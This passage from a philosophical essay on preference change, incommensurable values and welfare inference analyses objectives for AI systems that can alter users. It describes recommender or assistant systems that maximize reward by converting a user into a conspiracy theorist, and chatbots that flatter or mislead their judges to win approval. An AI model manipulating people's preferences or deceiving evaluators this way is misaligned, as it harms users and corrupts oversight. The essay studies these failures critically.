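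Pettigrew pointed out that a person can be uncertain about her own utilities, just as she can about the weather. If she thinks it 60% likely that she would rate parenthood at 9 and 40% likely that she would rate it at 2, its expected utility is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, which she can compare with her rating of life without children. This is a good reply to the epistemic half of Paul's argument, but it doesn't address the personal half, because she still has to decide whether the ratings she would give as a mother should outweigh the ones she gives now.

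Before a woman has a child, an observer can't learn from her choices how much she would value parenthood, because she doesn't know this herself. Her choices afterwards show the values of someone whom parenthood has changed.

Paul treats such changes as the result of a decision. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes them as something people often work at for years. Her example is a student who takes a class in classical music because she wants to learn to love it, though she has trouble staying attentive through a symphony. If she only wanted to get a good mark or impress her friends, she would have no reason to keep listening after the course ended. But she can't be acting on a full appreciation of the music either, because she doesn't have it yet. Callard says that she acts on a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value she grasps only in part and expects to understand better.

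Carroll and colleagues group Callard with Paul as holding that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self. This describes Callard's view poorly, since her purpose was to explain how a person can rationally try to acquire values. In her example, a student knows that her present grasp of music is inadequate and wants to improve it. A helper who considered only how much the student enjoys a symphony now would switch it off and do her a disservice.

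Callard's account doesn't help a person who has no such aim, or whose aim is misguided, as a cult recruit's may be when he tries hard to love the cult. And a record of the student's listening would look much like one from someone who already loved symphonies but was too tired to concentrate.

### When a helper can change the person

Carroll and colleagues treat the question as one that faces the designer of an AI system. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. In their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, there is a whole family of reward functions R_θ. The parameter θ stands for the person's frame of mind, and the transition rule

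T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in frame of mind θ, leads to state s′ and frame of mind θ′. An action can therefore change the world, the person, or both. Carroll and colleagues let θ include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because the methods that engineers use to learn rewards don't separate them.

Their main example is Bob. At each step a system can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or returns him to that condition. His two reward functions score the two actions as follows:

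| Bob's frame of mind | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | 100 |

Before his conversion, Bob wants never to see such material, even if he later comes to believe it, but afterward he wants to see it always. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

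Now suppose that the system maximises Bob's reward as he experiences it from moment to moment. If it leaves him alone for H steps, it collects 10 × H. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, it gets −100 for the first step, which the original Bob scores, and 100 for each later step, which the converted Bob scores. The total is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × H − 200

Over two steps, converting Bob yields 0 and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, converting him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30, and the gap widens with more steps. The system therefore does best by converting Bob whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

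This doesn't depend much on the particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for cases where the system can change a person once, irreversibly, and each action has only one possible result. If the system can achieve a higher average reward after the change than without it, then every optimal plan includes the change when the horizon is long enough. However strongly the original person objects, the objection lowers the total reward only once, while the gains from the change continue to add up.

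One might object that Bob's −100 must be too small, because if conversion horrified him, he would have given a number large enough to outweigh everything his converted self might enjoy. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own numbers in turn, and so on without end. The objection works only if there is a correct common scale, which Pettigrew's weighted average also needed.

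### Eight objectives

Converting Bob is the best plan only under one objective, and the designer could choose another. Carroll and colleagues compare eight, which differ mostly in whose reward function scores each step:

| Objective | How it scores a plan | What the system does with the original Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person as he is at each step | Converts him |
| Final reward | By the person as he is at the end | Converts him |
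| Initial reward | By the person as he was at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural-shift reward | By the person as he would have been without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system must not alter how he changes | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | By the present person, one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | By one reward function that the designer picks | Depends on the pick |
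| Unambiguous desirability | Every reward function he could have must rate the plan at least as high as inaction | Leaves him alone |

Real-time reward is the closest of the eight to Bykvist's approach, because each self scores the part of life that he lives. Carroll and colleagues give an example that is even more awkward for it. Suppose a person's original reward function gives 5 for inaction and 0 for influence, and his altered one gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. Both selves want the system to leave him alone. Over four steps, inaction yields 20. Influencing him for three steps and stopping at the last yields 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65, so a system that maximizes the total influences him, which neither self wants. Saying that he is better off with the higher numbers assumes that the numbers mean the same thing for both selves, and it overrides the one point on which they agree.

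Final reward has some appeal, since people are often best able to judge a period of their lives in hindsight. With Bob it does worse than real-time reward. It leaves out the original Bob's −100, so the system should convert him even if it has only one step, for a score of 100 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, where people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot that flatters or misleads its judges into approval also gets a high score.

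Scoring by the initial reward function applies the present-aim theory at the time the system starts work. This protects the original Bob, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, then under this rule the system should keep him one, and convert him again if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every so often may not help, because if the system never lets him recover, he will keep asking for conspiracy theories.

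A system that maximizes a person's initial reward function may still change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant could encourage him, but if he becomes a poet, he will hate it and rate his life at −10 per step. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward function would make him a poet and keep him one. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant gets him to two by frightening him into aiming for three. The original Charlie would rate that outcome at 0, his highest possible rating, but the anxious new Charlie rates it at −5.

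To avoid lock-in, a designer could score each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. This natural-shift objective allows for people growing up or changing their minds, but it gives the system no reason to help anyone change for the better in ways that would not have happened anyway. It also works badly for Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the assistant again makes him a miserable poet.

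The constrained objective rules this out by requiring the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. The system maximises real-time reward within that limit. In most of the examples, the only plan that meets the constraint is to do nothing. A music teacher under the same constraint could play Callard's student only music that would not affect her taste.

With myopic reward, the system ignores everything after the next step, so it has no incentive to change Bob for the sake of later reward. But some influence raises reward immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, and a myopic system doesn't account for that loss. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues consider a video service that always recommends the item with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session.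 The service plans only one recommendation at a time. But if it keeps retraining its predictions on the sessions its own recommendations produce, it can, under idealised conditions, arrive at the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session.

Privileged reward avoids all these problems if the designer picks the right reward function. The designer could pick the idealised preferences from the previous section, but would then face all their difficulties. Picking Derek's ambition would again make him miserable.

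The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own. A plan π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the total reward that R_θ would be expected to assign. Among such plans, the system picks one that no other plan beats for one reward function without doing worse for another. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook and the teacher she might become disagree about which career is better, but both of them, and the present Taylor too, think that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The system may therefore push her either way.

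Pettigrew made a similar proposal in 2022 about nudges, small changes in how options are presented that steer people's choices. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have changed how she judges, and proposed requiring her approval both before and after.

This standard is attractive because it needs no common scale, but agreement is rare, and in Bob's case only inaction passes. "Every reachable θ" also includes frames of mind that would exist only if the system produced them. Suppose that Bob's neighbour keeps sending him conspiracy theories and the system could filter them out. A converted Bob would object to the filter, so he has a veto, even if the filter would prevent him from ever existing. Under Bykvist's principle, that objection wouldn't count,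 because the converted Bob never lives the life with the filter. But the principle also leads back towards letting each self score its own life, which is what led to Bob's conversion in the first place.

These examples establish that each objective can fail, which is all Carroll and colleagues need for their main claim. The examples don't show how often such failures would occur with real people, whose reward functions nobody would know exactly.

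### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues give an example very different from Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. When she is energetic, she rates being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she won't feel like it.

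Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, and the two actions have the same effects. Yet many people who think it clearly wrong to convert Bob would think it acceptable, or even kind, to nudge Diana. The kind of objective Carroll and colleagues consider scores each possible course of events using only the states, actions and reward functions in the model. These have the same structure in both cases, so any general objective of this kind gives the same verdict on both. If the right verdicts differ, every such objective is wrong about one of them.

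The argument requires only that the story can affect the verdict, which is hard to deny. If the trainer worked by convincing Diana that her friends found her disgusting, most people would change their verdict, and the numbers could stay the same. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the verdicts differing in the original case, which someone could deny. Perhaps Diana is entitled to her evening on the sofa, and Carroll and colleagues themselves mention the risk of paternalism.

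A better objection is that the model is incomplete. Bob comes to believe falsehoods and Diana doesn't, so a good model would include beliefs. It could also include what each of them thinks about being changed. The original model can't directly represent that someone wants to grow fonder of exercise but doesn't want to be tricked into it. Carroll and colleagues agree that letting reward functions score changes from one frame of mind to another might help, but they doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant in practice.

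The objection seems right within its limits, and it supports their conclusion. The modeller needs a view about what makes influence legitimate before deciding that the model should include deception but not the colour of Diana's sofa. One such view is the earlier contrast between Elster's fox, whose preference changed without his noticing, and a person who deliberately trains her own tastes. It concerns how a preference came about, which the two sets of scores leave out.

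Making θ part of the state and going back to a single reward function also does not help. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward function can represent any objective a designer settles on, provided that the state includes the whole history. The designer still has to choose that objective, and so decide whose preferences count.

### Limits on how far a system may shift preferences

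Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the premise that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever their designers intend. They propose to limit the influence instead of forbidding it. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy for comparison. The divergence at time t is the distance between the preferences expected under each:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

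A policy is admissible only if Δ(t) never exceeds a maximum δ and its sum over the whole period stays within a budget B. Kanwal and Tran describe B as a limit on total change and δ as a limit on the speed of change.

The formulas don't quite do this. Suppose that an ordering app influences how strongly the canteen customer prefers lentils, measured in points, and that her preference would stay the same without the app. Let δ be 1 and B be 5. An app that shifts her preference by a full point overnight and then lets it drift back is within both limits. One that shifts it by a steady 0.2 points a week exceeds δ, the supposed speed limit, in week six, when her preference is 1.2 points from the baseline. An app that shifts it once by half a point, and leaves it there, adds half a point to the total each week and exceeds B in week eleven. So δ limits distance from the baseline, and B limits that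 distance multiplied by time. To limit speed, Kanwal and Tran would have to cap how much the divergence grows from one week to the next.

The formula also compares averages, so if an app were equally likely to push a person five points in either direction, her expected preference would match the baseline and the divergence would be zero. These faults look fixable, for instance by comparing whole distributions instead of averages.

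A subtler problem is that an assistant can influence people by keeping them the same. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that holds a picture M of its user's values V. At each step the picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards her values, and her values move a fraction α of the way towards the picture, because she relies on an assistant that behaves accordingly. Suppose that her values and the picture both stood at 0, and she then changes her mind and moves to 1. With all other influences switched off, the two meet at

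λ / (λ + α)

If λ is 0.1 and α is 0.3, she ends up at 0.25. The assistant has reversed three quarters of her change of mind, even though it was built only to match her. If λ is 0.5 instead, she ends up at about 0.63.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt to changing values, and they cite Paul's work as a reason not to anchor people to the values they hold now. Their model includes an optimal set of values for the current social environment, so it assumes that some changes are improvements without showing that they are. They also say that resisting a social trend can be a moral duty. In their model, λ works much like the weights in Pettigrew's proposal. The assistant represents the user's values as a weighted average of her past values, and a smaller λ gives more weight to her distant past. A large λ protects her from lock-in, but it would also make the assistant adapt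 quickly to a Bob whom somebody else had just converted.

Kanwal and Tran's limit could detect the lock-in, as long as it measures divergence from where the person would have been without the assistant. She would have been at 1 and is at 0.25, so the divergence is 0.75. If the baseline were her values before she changed her mind, the divergence would be only 0.25, and the assistant would look better the more it held her back.

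So much depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. But tutors vary in quality, and picking one for comparison means deciding which changes a pupil ought to undergo. Even minimal intervention can be hard to define. Carroll and colleagues list what researchers have used as a neutral baseline for social media: a feed with the newest posts first, random recommendations, a different recommender, or no platform at all. A service could stay within its limits under one of these baselines and exceed them under another.

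A limit on distance would also permit a small change for the worse and forbid a large one for the better. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions. One is that the person, judging by her final preferences, should endorse the outcome, but the converted Bob would gladly do so. A more useful condition is that the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs on which the person's preferences depend. Because this condition concerns how the change comes about, it would rule out feeding Bob falsehoods without ruling out every nudge to Diana. But it applies only to matters of fact, and somebody has to judge what the facts are.

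Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. This applies to the women in Nussbaum's village, whom a government programme led to think about their lack of clean water. Measured against that baseline, the programme might well exceed any limit on influence. A planner could change the baseline to allow the programme, but only after deciding that the women's earlier acceptance of their situation should not count.

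## Incommensurable goods and what choices can show of them

Many philosophers think that, for some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equally good. The reward functions that score Bob's and Diana's options cannot represent such pairs. If stew and lentils are such a pair, the canteen customer may never have had a preference between them that could change.

### The small-improvement argument

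In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, with neither career seeming better than the other. It is tempting to conclude that the careers are equally good, like two 50-euro notes. The small-improvement argument tests this conclusion by making one career slightly better, say with a pay rise of 500 euros a year for the lawyer:

1. Law is neither better nor worse than music.
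2. Law with the rise is better than law without it.
3. Law with the rise is not better than music.
4. Therefore law and music are not equally good.

The last step works because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. If someone adds a coin to one of the banknotes, the note and coin together are worth more than the other note. If the careers were equally good, adding 500 euros to one would likewise settle the choice between them, but this seems wrong to someone who finds the choice hard. So neither career is better and they are not equal, which makes them incommensurable.

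The argument also works with "she prefers" in place of "is better", and then it shows that her preferences are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces this version to the 1950s, when Duncan Luce published it and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The two versions can give different results, since a person may have no preference between two options even though one is better for her. Her choices are more direct evidence of what she prefers than of what is better for her.

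Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between the goals behind them. Money and music are very different goods, but almost anyone would rank a fine legal career above a miserable one in a failing orchestra. The stakes can also be low. Wang's examples range from Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother, to a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. For the canteen customer, the small improvement could be a free coffee with the stew. If she can't rank stew and lentils, and still can't when the stew comes with coffee, she isn't indifferent between the two meals.

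### Ignorance, vagueness, parity or no relation at all

The argument depends on steps 1 and 3, which are judgments about a hard case. Perhaps one career is better and the person doesn't know which. Careers last for decades and are hard to predict, so this must be true of many hard choices. Wang doubts it is true of all of them. Even if Sartre's student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, he would still have had to decide how much each mattered.

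If ignorance explains the hesitation, one of the two choices may be a mistake, and it makes sense to look for more information. The small rise should also have more effect than it seems to. Suppose a woman thinks law is equally likely to be worth 60 or 80 to her, and music would be worth 70. Both have an expected value of 70. A rise worth 1 point lifts law's expected value to 71, so if she goes by expected value she should now choose law, although she still doesn't know which career is better. If she is still as undecided as before, ignorance doesn't fully explain her hesitation, unless she can't put probabilities on the outcomes at all.

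John Broome attributes the problem to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after we count their hairs, because "bald" has no sharp boundary. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. If so, it is neither true nor false that law is better than music, and it is a mistake to deny it, as step 1 does. Nicolas Espinoza similarly objected in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument fails to distinguish incomparable options from vague comparisons. Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but his argument relies on a principle about comparative words to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

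On the vagueness view, neither career is clearly a mistake. The woman may choose either, or first decide more precisely what she will count as a better life. Ruth Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule out vagueness, but she thinks hard choices differ from borderline baldness. Once people agree to call a borderline man bald, there is nothing left to find out, but if the woman stipulates that law counts as "better", she still has to work out how the two careers compare. Chang calls this the resolutional remainder. Her reply is more convincing for careers than for lunches, where a stipulation may be all that anyone wants.

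Chang thinks such options are on a par, a fourth way for two things to compare besides better, worse and equal. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She thinks neither was, and that they weren't equally creative either. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, with each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. A small difference in creativity can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

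This reasoning resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain is still a heap. Elson (2014) argues for this comparison in *Heaps and Chains*. If "comparable" is vague, many small steps can lead from items that are clearly comparable to items that clearly are not, without any one step making the difference.

Chang holds that a person can choose rationally between options on a par, but that she must commit herself to one rather than pick arbitrarily. Raz thought that in cases like the two careers, none of these relations holds, not even parity. On his view, reason permits either career, and the person can follow her inclination without making a mistake. Wang agrees with Chang about Sartre's student but sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona.

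### Representing a missing preference

The simplest way to represent incomplete preferences is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs of options uncompared. For the canteen customer, stew with coffee might rank above stew alone, with neither ranked against lentils.

A set of utility functions can show where the gaps come from. Suppose the stew scores 8 for enjoyment and 4 for health, and the lentils score 4 and 8. Coffee raises the stew's enjoyment score to 8.2. The customer thinks it reasonable to give enjoyment a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, or anything in between, with the rest going to health. At the two ends of that range, the totals are:

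| Weight on enjoyment | Stew | Stew with coffee | Lentils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.60 | 5.68 | 6.40 |
| 0.6 | 6.40 | 6.52 | 5.60 |

She prefers one option to another only if it ranks higher under every weighting. Stew with coffee ranks above plain stew under all of them, but whether stew ranks above lentils depends on the weighting, with or without the coffee. Stew would rank higher under every weighting only if the canteen raised its enjoyment score above 10. If she had a single fixed weight of 0.5, stew and lentils would tie at 6, and adding coffee would put the stew ahead. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz compare such a set of rankings to a jury in a person's head.

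Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention giving each option an interval instead of a number, but intervals can lose information. The stew's total runs from 5.60 to 6.40, and the total for stew with coffee runs from 5.68 to 6.52. These ranges overlap, so a rule that required one whole interval to lie above the other would not rank stew with coffee higher, even though the coffee is an improvement.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe two rules for using the set of utility functions, which can differ when there are more than two options. The first permits any option that no other single option beats under every utility function. The second permits only options that come first under at least one. Suppose the canteen adds a soup that scores 5.9 for both enjoyment and health, and so 5.9 under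 every weighting. Neither the stew nor the lentils beats it under every weighting, so the first rule permits it. But under every weighting at least one of them beats it, so the second rule excludes it. If the customer orders the soup, she may be following the first rule, or she may be following the second and have made a mistake.

### Money pumps

Earlier, a stamp collector with circular preferences paid to swap stamps until she had lost 30 cents. Incomplete preferences seem to expose people to a similar loss. Suppose the customer has a voucher for stew with coffee, and someone offers her a lentil voucher for it. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. He then offers her a voucher for stew alone in exchange for the lentil voucher. She has no preference between these either, so she may accept again. She would then have given up the coffee and received nothing for it.

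The stamp collector preferred each stamp she was offered to the one she had. The customer has no such reason to trade, so the example shows that she could lose her coffee, but not that her preferences would lead her to. She can also protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. After trading stew with coffee for lentils, she would refuse to trade the lentils for plain stew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Elliott Thornley and Steve Petersen in arguing that agents can avoid exploitation without the complete, consistent preferences that expected utility theory requires.

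She has no preference between lentils and plain stew, so she goes against none by refusing the swap. This is a reply to critics who may object that the policy lets an irrelevant past affect her choice, since the dishes are the same whatever she held before. The policy works, but it requires her to remember what she has turned down.

It also makes her preferences harder to infer from her choices. A second customer who has the same incomplete preferences but started with lentils may accept the plain stew that the first customer refuses. An observer who saw only their responses to that last offer would conclude that the first customer preferred lentils and the second preferred stew. To avoid this mistake, the observer would need to know what each customer had previously held and turned down.

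### What choice frequencies can show

An observer might hope to detect a missing preference by watching many choices. Suppose the customer takes stew with coffee over plain stew 95% of the time, and splits her choices evenly between plain stew and lentils. How often should she take stew with coffee over lentils?

If she has one utility function and makes random errors, the answer is about 95%. The even split then means that stew and lentils have the same utility, so stew with coffee is as far above lentils as it is above stew. Noisily rational choice gives this answer, and so does a model in which each dish's utility gets its own independent, normally distributed error. If she took stew with coffee only 10 times out of 20, that would be strong evidence against both models, since under either one the probability of a result that low is less than one in ten million.

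One would expect a rate near 50% if the dishes were incommensurable and the coffee didn't settle the choice, but also if she had complete preferences and her errors for similar options were correlated. On a day when beef smells especially good to her, she overrates both versions of the stew by about the same amount. This error cancels out when she compares the two stews, so the coffee determines her choice. When she compares either stew with lentils, the error remains and can easily outweigh the value of a coffee.

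Suppose all three errors have the same spread, the errors for the two stews have correlation ρ, and the error for lentils is independent of both. If she still takes stew with coffee over plain stew 95% of the time, she takes it over lentils with probability

Φ(1.645 × √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ(1.645) is 95%.

| Correlation ρ | Stew with coffee over lentils |
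|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 57% |

A correlation of 0.99 is plausible because the two options are the same stew and differ only by a cup of coffee. The frequencies can therefore refute the assumption of independent errors, which engineers often make, but they can't show that the customer has no preference.

A result by Benavoli and colleagues helps explain why the two accounts are so hard to separate. They consider a rational person with two utility functions who has to choose between options she can't rank. She weights the two functions and picks the option with the higher total, but the weight varies a little from one occasion to the next. In the canteen example, say her weight on enjoyment averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She always takes stew with coffee over plain stew, because every weight favours it. She takes plain stew over lentils whenever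 the weight is above 0.5, which is half the time. Adding coffee to the stew lowers that threshold only to about 0.488, so she takes stew with coffee over lentils about 55% of the time.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that, to an observer, she looks approximately like someone who has a single utility function and makes errors, with larger errors when the two options involve a trade-off. In the model she makes no mistakes, and the apparent errors come from forcing her to choose between options she can't rank.

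Even this inconclusive test can't be run on the canteen log, because the canteen never offered stew with coffee. Picking without a preference also doesn't have to produce an even split, because a customer who kept to her first pick out of habit would look like someone with a strong preference.

### Wang's two problems for optimisers

Wang argues that AI systems designed as optimisers can't recognise hard choices, and calls this the Identification Problem. Many such systems combine several goals into one score. The software that plans a self-driving car's path, for example, usually adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Any single score ranks one option above the other or makes them equal, so it can't represent two options when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

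Other systems use Pareto optimisation, which discards an option if another is better on some goal and no worse on the rest. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of policies for sharing organs between regions, eliminated the needlessly bad ones, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. But Pareto optimisation doesn't show which of the remaining choices are hard. Wang's extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If having cake is one of the goals, neither option eliminates the other, though nobody would find the choice hard. Two equally good options can also both remain, just as two incommensurable ones can.

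A chatbot will readily call a choice hard and give sensible reasons. Wang replies that it is only predicting text and isn't weighing options that matter to it. That reply rests on a disputed view of what chatbots do, and it matters less to a user who only wants hard choices flagged. His stronger reply is that although engineers can measure how evenly a program spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, an even spread may come from uncertainty or equally good options as easily as from incommensurability.

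Wang sketches a possible solution. A system could contain many reward models with slightly different weights and treat a choice as hard when they disagree. These models correspond to the set of utility functions in the canteen example, so the Identification Problem concerns how engineers now build optimisers and isn't a limit on all machines. Wang has not tested the idea, and someone would have to decide which weights are reasonable. Engineers also already use disagreement between models to represent uncertainty about a single correct answer. Wang interprets the disagreement differently, because he thinks there is no correct weighting to find, but the system would do the same calculation under either interpretation.

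A system that recognised a hard choice would still have to act. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that keeping several goals separate only postpones the problem, because when the system acts it must weight them implicitly, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person. Chang favours having machines stop and ask. Wang objects that this would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could be dangerous at speed.

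Sartre's student could also think about his choice until he came to prefer fighting, without learning any new facts. Wang calls this resolving the choice, and thinks it would let the student remake himself in a way that a coin toss could not. He argues that no known AI system can revise its goals in a comparable way, because even programs that modify themselves follow procedures that people designed. He calls this the Resolution Problem. He admits that he can't prove the claim and relies on expert opinion. He is also unsure whether anyone should want to solve the problem, since a system free to change its goals might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

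Resolution is another possible explanation of the canteen record. The customer may have picked stew arbitrarily for ten weeks, then thought about the choice for the first time and come to prefer lentils. In that case she formed a preference in week eleven without giving one up. An algorithm designed to detect preference change would probably identify her preference for lentils correctly but wrongly infer that she had preferred stew before.

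### Letting people report that they cannot rank

Most preference data can't record such gaps because the people supplying it have to pick one of two answers. Wang points out that someone who trains a system on his choice of Lisbon can't tell whether he preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it by deliberating.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that two options are incomparable. They argue from a simple model in which a robot can carry out its plan, do nothing or defer to a person, who may switch it off. If asking carries no penalty and the person chooses without error, the robot never does worse by deferring. If she makes errors and the robot is certain of her utility function, deferring is never its best option, because it expects to choose better than she would. Forcing a rational person to choose between incomparable options makes her look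 as if she makes errors, so an overconfident robot will overrule her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she can return both options instead, deferring to her is again never worse than the alternatives.

They also show in a computer simulation that a program can recover two utility functions from 100 choices in which the simulated person may keep more than one option. It recovers the functions only up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same. The simulated person follows the rule exactly, but real people may not, and Wang doubts that they could. "Incommensurable" is not an everyday concept, and an extra button with that label would be useful only if people could reliably distinguish it from "equally good" and "not sure". Training a small group of experts to do this might give better data, but the experts would not represent everyone else.

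Benavoli and colleagues discuss another model that supports this doubt. Suppose the customer has a single utility function but can't notice differences of 1 or less. Stew is worth 0 to her, lentils 0.5 and stew with coffee 1.2. She can tell that stew with coffee is better than plain stew, but she can't rank lentils against plain stew (a difference of 0.5) or against stew with coffee (a difference of 0.7). Her answers are exactly those in the small-improvement argument, even though her utility function ranks all three options.

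Asking people whether a free coffee would settle the matter avoids philosophical vocabulary. A firm no is good evidence that they aren't indifferent, but ignorance, vagueness or poor discrimination could also explain it. The same ambiguity affects experiments that let people defer a choice or leave it to chance, and surveys in which people's answers to hard moral cases shift.

The ambiguity does little harm for some purposes. A cook who learns that his customer can't rank the two dishes has a reason to ask her before ordering a year's supply of either, whatever the explanation. The explanation matters more when he tries to help her decide. Offering her a spoonful of the lentils can help if she is unsure how they taste, but not if she knows both dishes well and still can't rank them.

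## Judging welfare from choices that conflict

Suppose stew and lentils are on offer every day, and the canteen customer, who knows how both taste, takes whichever one is on the poster by the door. A cook who uses her choices to learn which lunch is better for her gets conflicting answers. Economists disagree about what he should do. Some would use only the comparisons on which her choices are consistent, and others would try to work out what she would choose if she made no mistakes.

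### A rule that never overrules choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, took the first approach. They separate the set of options a person can choose from, X, from any other feature of the situation that may sway her, d, such as the poster. If C(X, d) is what she would choose in that situation, then x is better for her than y, written x P* y, when

y ∉ C(X, d) for every situation (X, d) that counts and in which both x and y are available.

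Put simply, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. Suppose the canteen also sells soup, and the customer would choose as follows:

| On offer | Stew poster | Lentil poster |
|---|---|---|
| Stew and lentils | Stew | Lentils |
| Stew and soup | Stew | Stew |
| Lentils and soup | Lentils | Lentils |
| All three | Stew | Lentils |

She never takes the soup when she could have stew or lentils, so both are better for her than soup. But her choice between stew and lentils depends on the poster, so the rule doesn't rank these two. The cook learns only not to give her soup.

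The rule can't produce a circle like the stamp collector's. If it ranked stew above lentils, lentils above soup, and soup above stew, she could not choose anything when all three were on offer, because she never takes a dish when one ranked above it is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs than theirs must sometimes rank another available option above one she chose.

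The word "never" makes the rule hard to satisfy, though. If she takes stew over soup 95% of the time and slips otherwise, the chance of no slips in 20 lunches is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Under noisily rational choice, every option has some chance of being picked, so an analyst who applied the rule literally to a long enough record would end up ranking nothing. He has to remove the slips first. He also needs a theory of her behaviour, in addition to the record, to work out what she would do in situations that nobody has observed.

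As with Erna and the last apple, a lot depends on how the observer describes the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking which features would stay the same if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The time at which the person decides is part of the situation, because the decision would no longer be hers if the planner made it. By this test, stew eaten in week three and stew eaten in week twelve are different options. The customer chose each of those lunches only once, so her switch from stew to lentils is not a conflict. To find out whether she was giving in to temptation, the observer would have to see her choose twice what to eat at the same lunch, once in advance and once on the day.

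### Discarding mistakes

The rule can rank more pairs when fewer situations count, because her choices then have fewer chances to conflict. Suppose the lentil poster covered the sign for the stew, and she thought the stew had sold out. Her choices under that poster then don't show that she would take lentils over stew. If the cook discards those choices, she never takes lentils when stew is available in the remaining ones, so the rule ranks stew as better for her.

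Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood her options or their consequences, and if she chooses differently when she understands them. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. This behavior doesn't show that the visitors are indifferent to being run over.

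The cook can't detect the misunderstanding from the choices alone, but could ask the customer what she thought was on offer or check whether the sign was visible from the queue. Bernheim and Rangel would also admit evidence from psychology and neuroscience. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards when the user meets cues associated with the drug, so choices made near those cues should not count.

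Limiting mistakes to factual errors avoids a circularity that Bernheim (2016) points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Economists often define mistakes as choices that go against a person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. Bernheim's own definition covers only errors about means, like that of the man who took a harmful tonic for his cough. If a woman knows what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, an analyst who thinks she ought to prefer pears disagrees with her but hasn't found a mistake.

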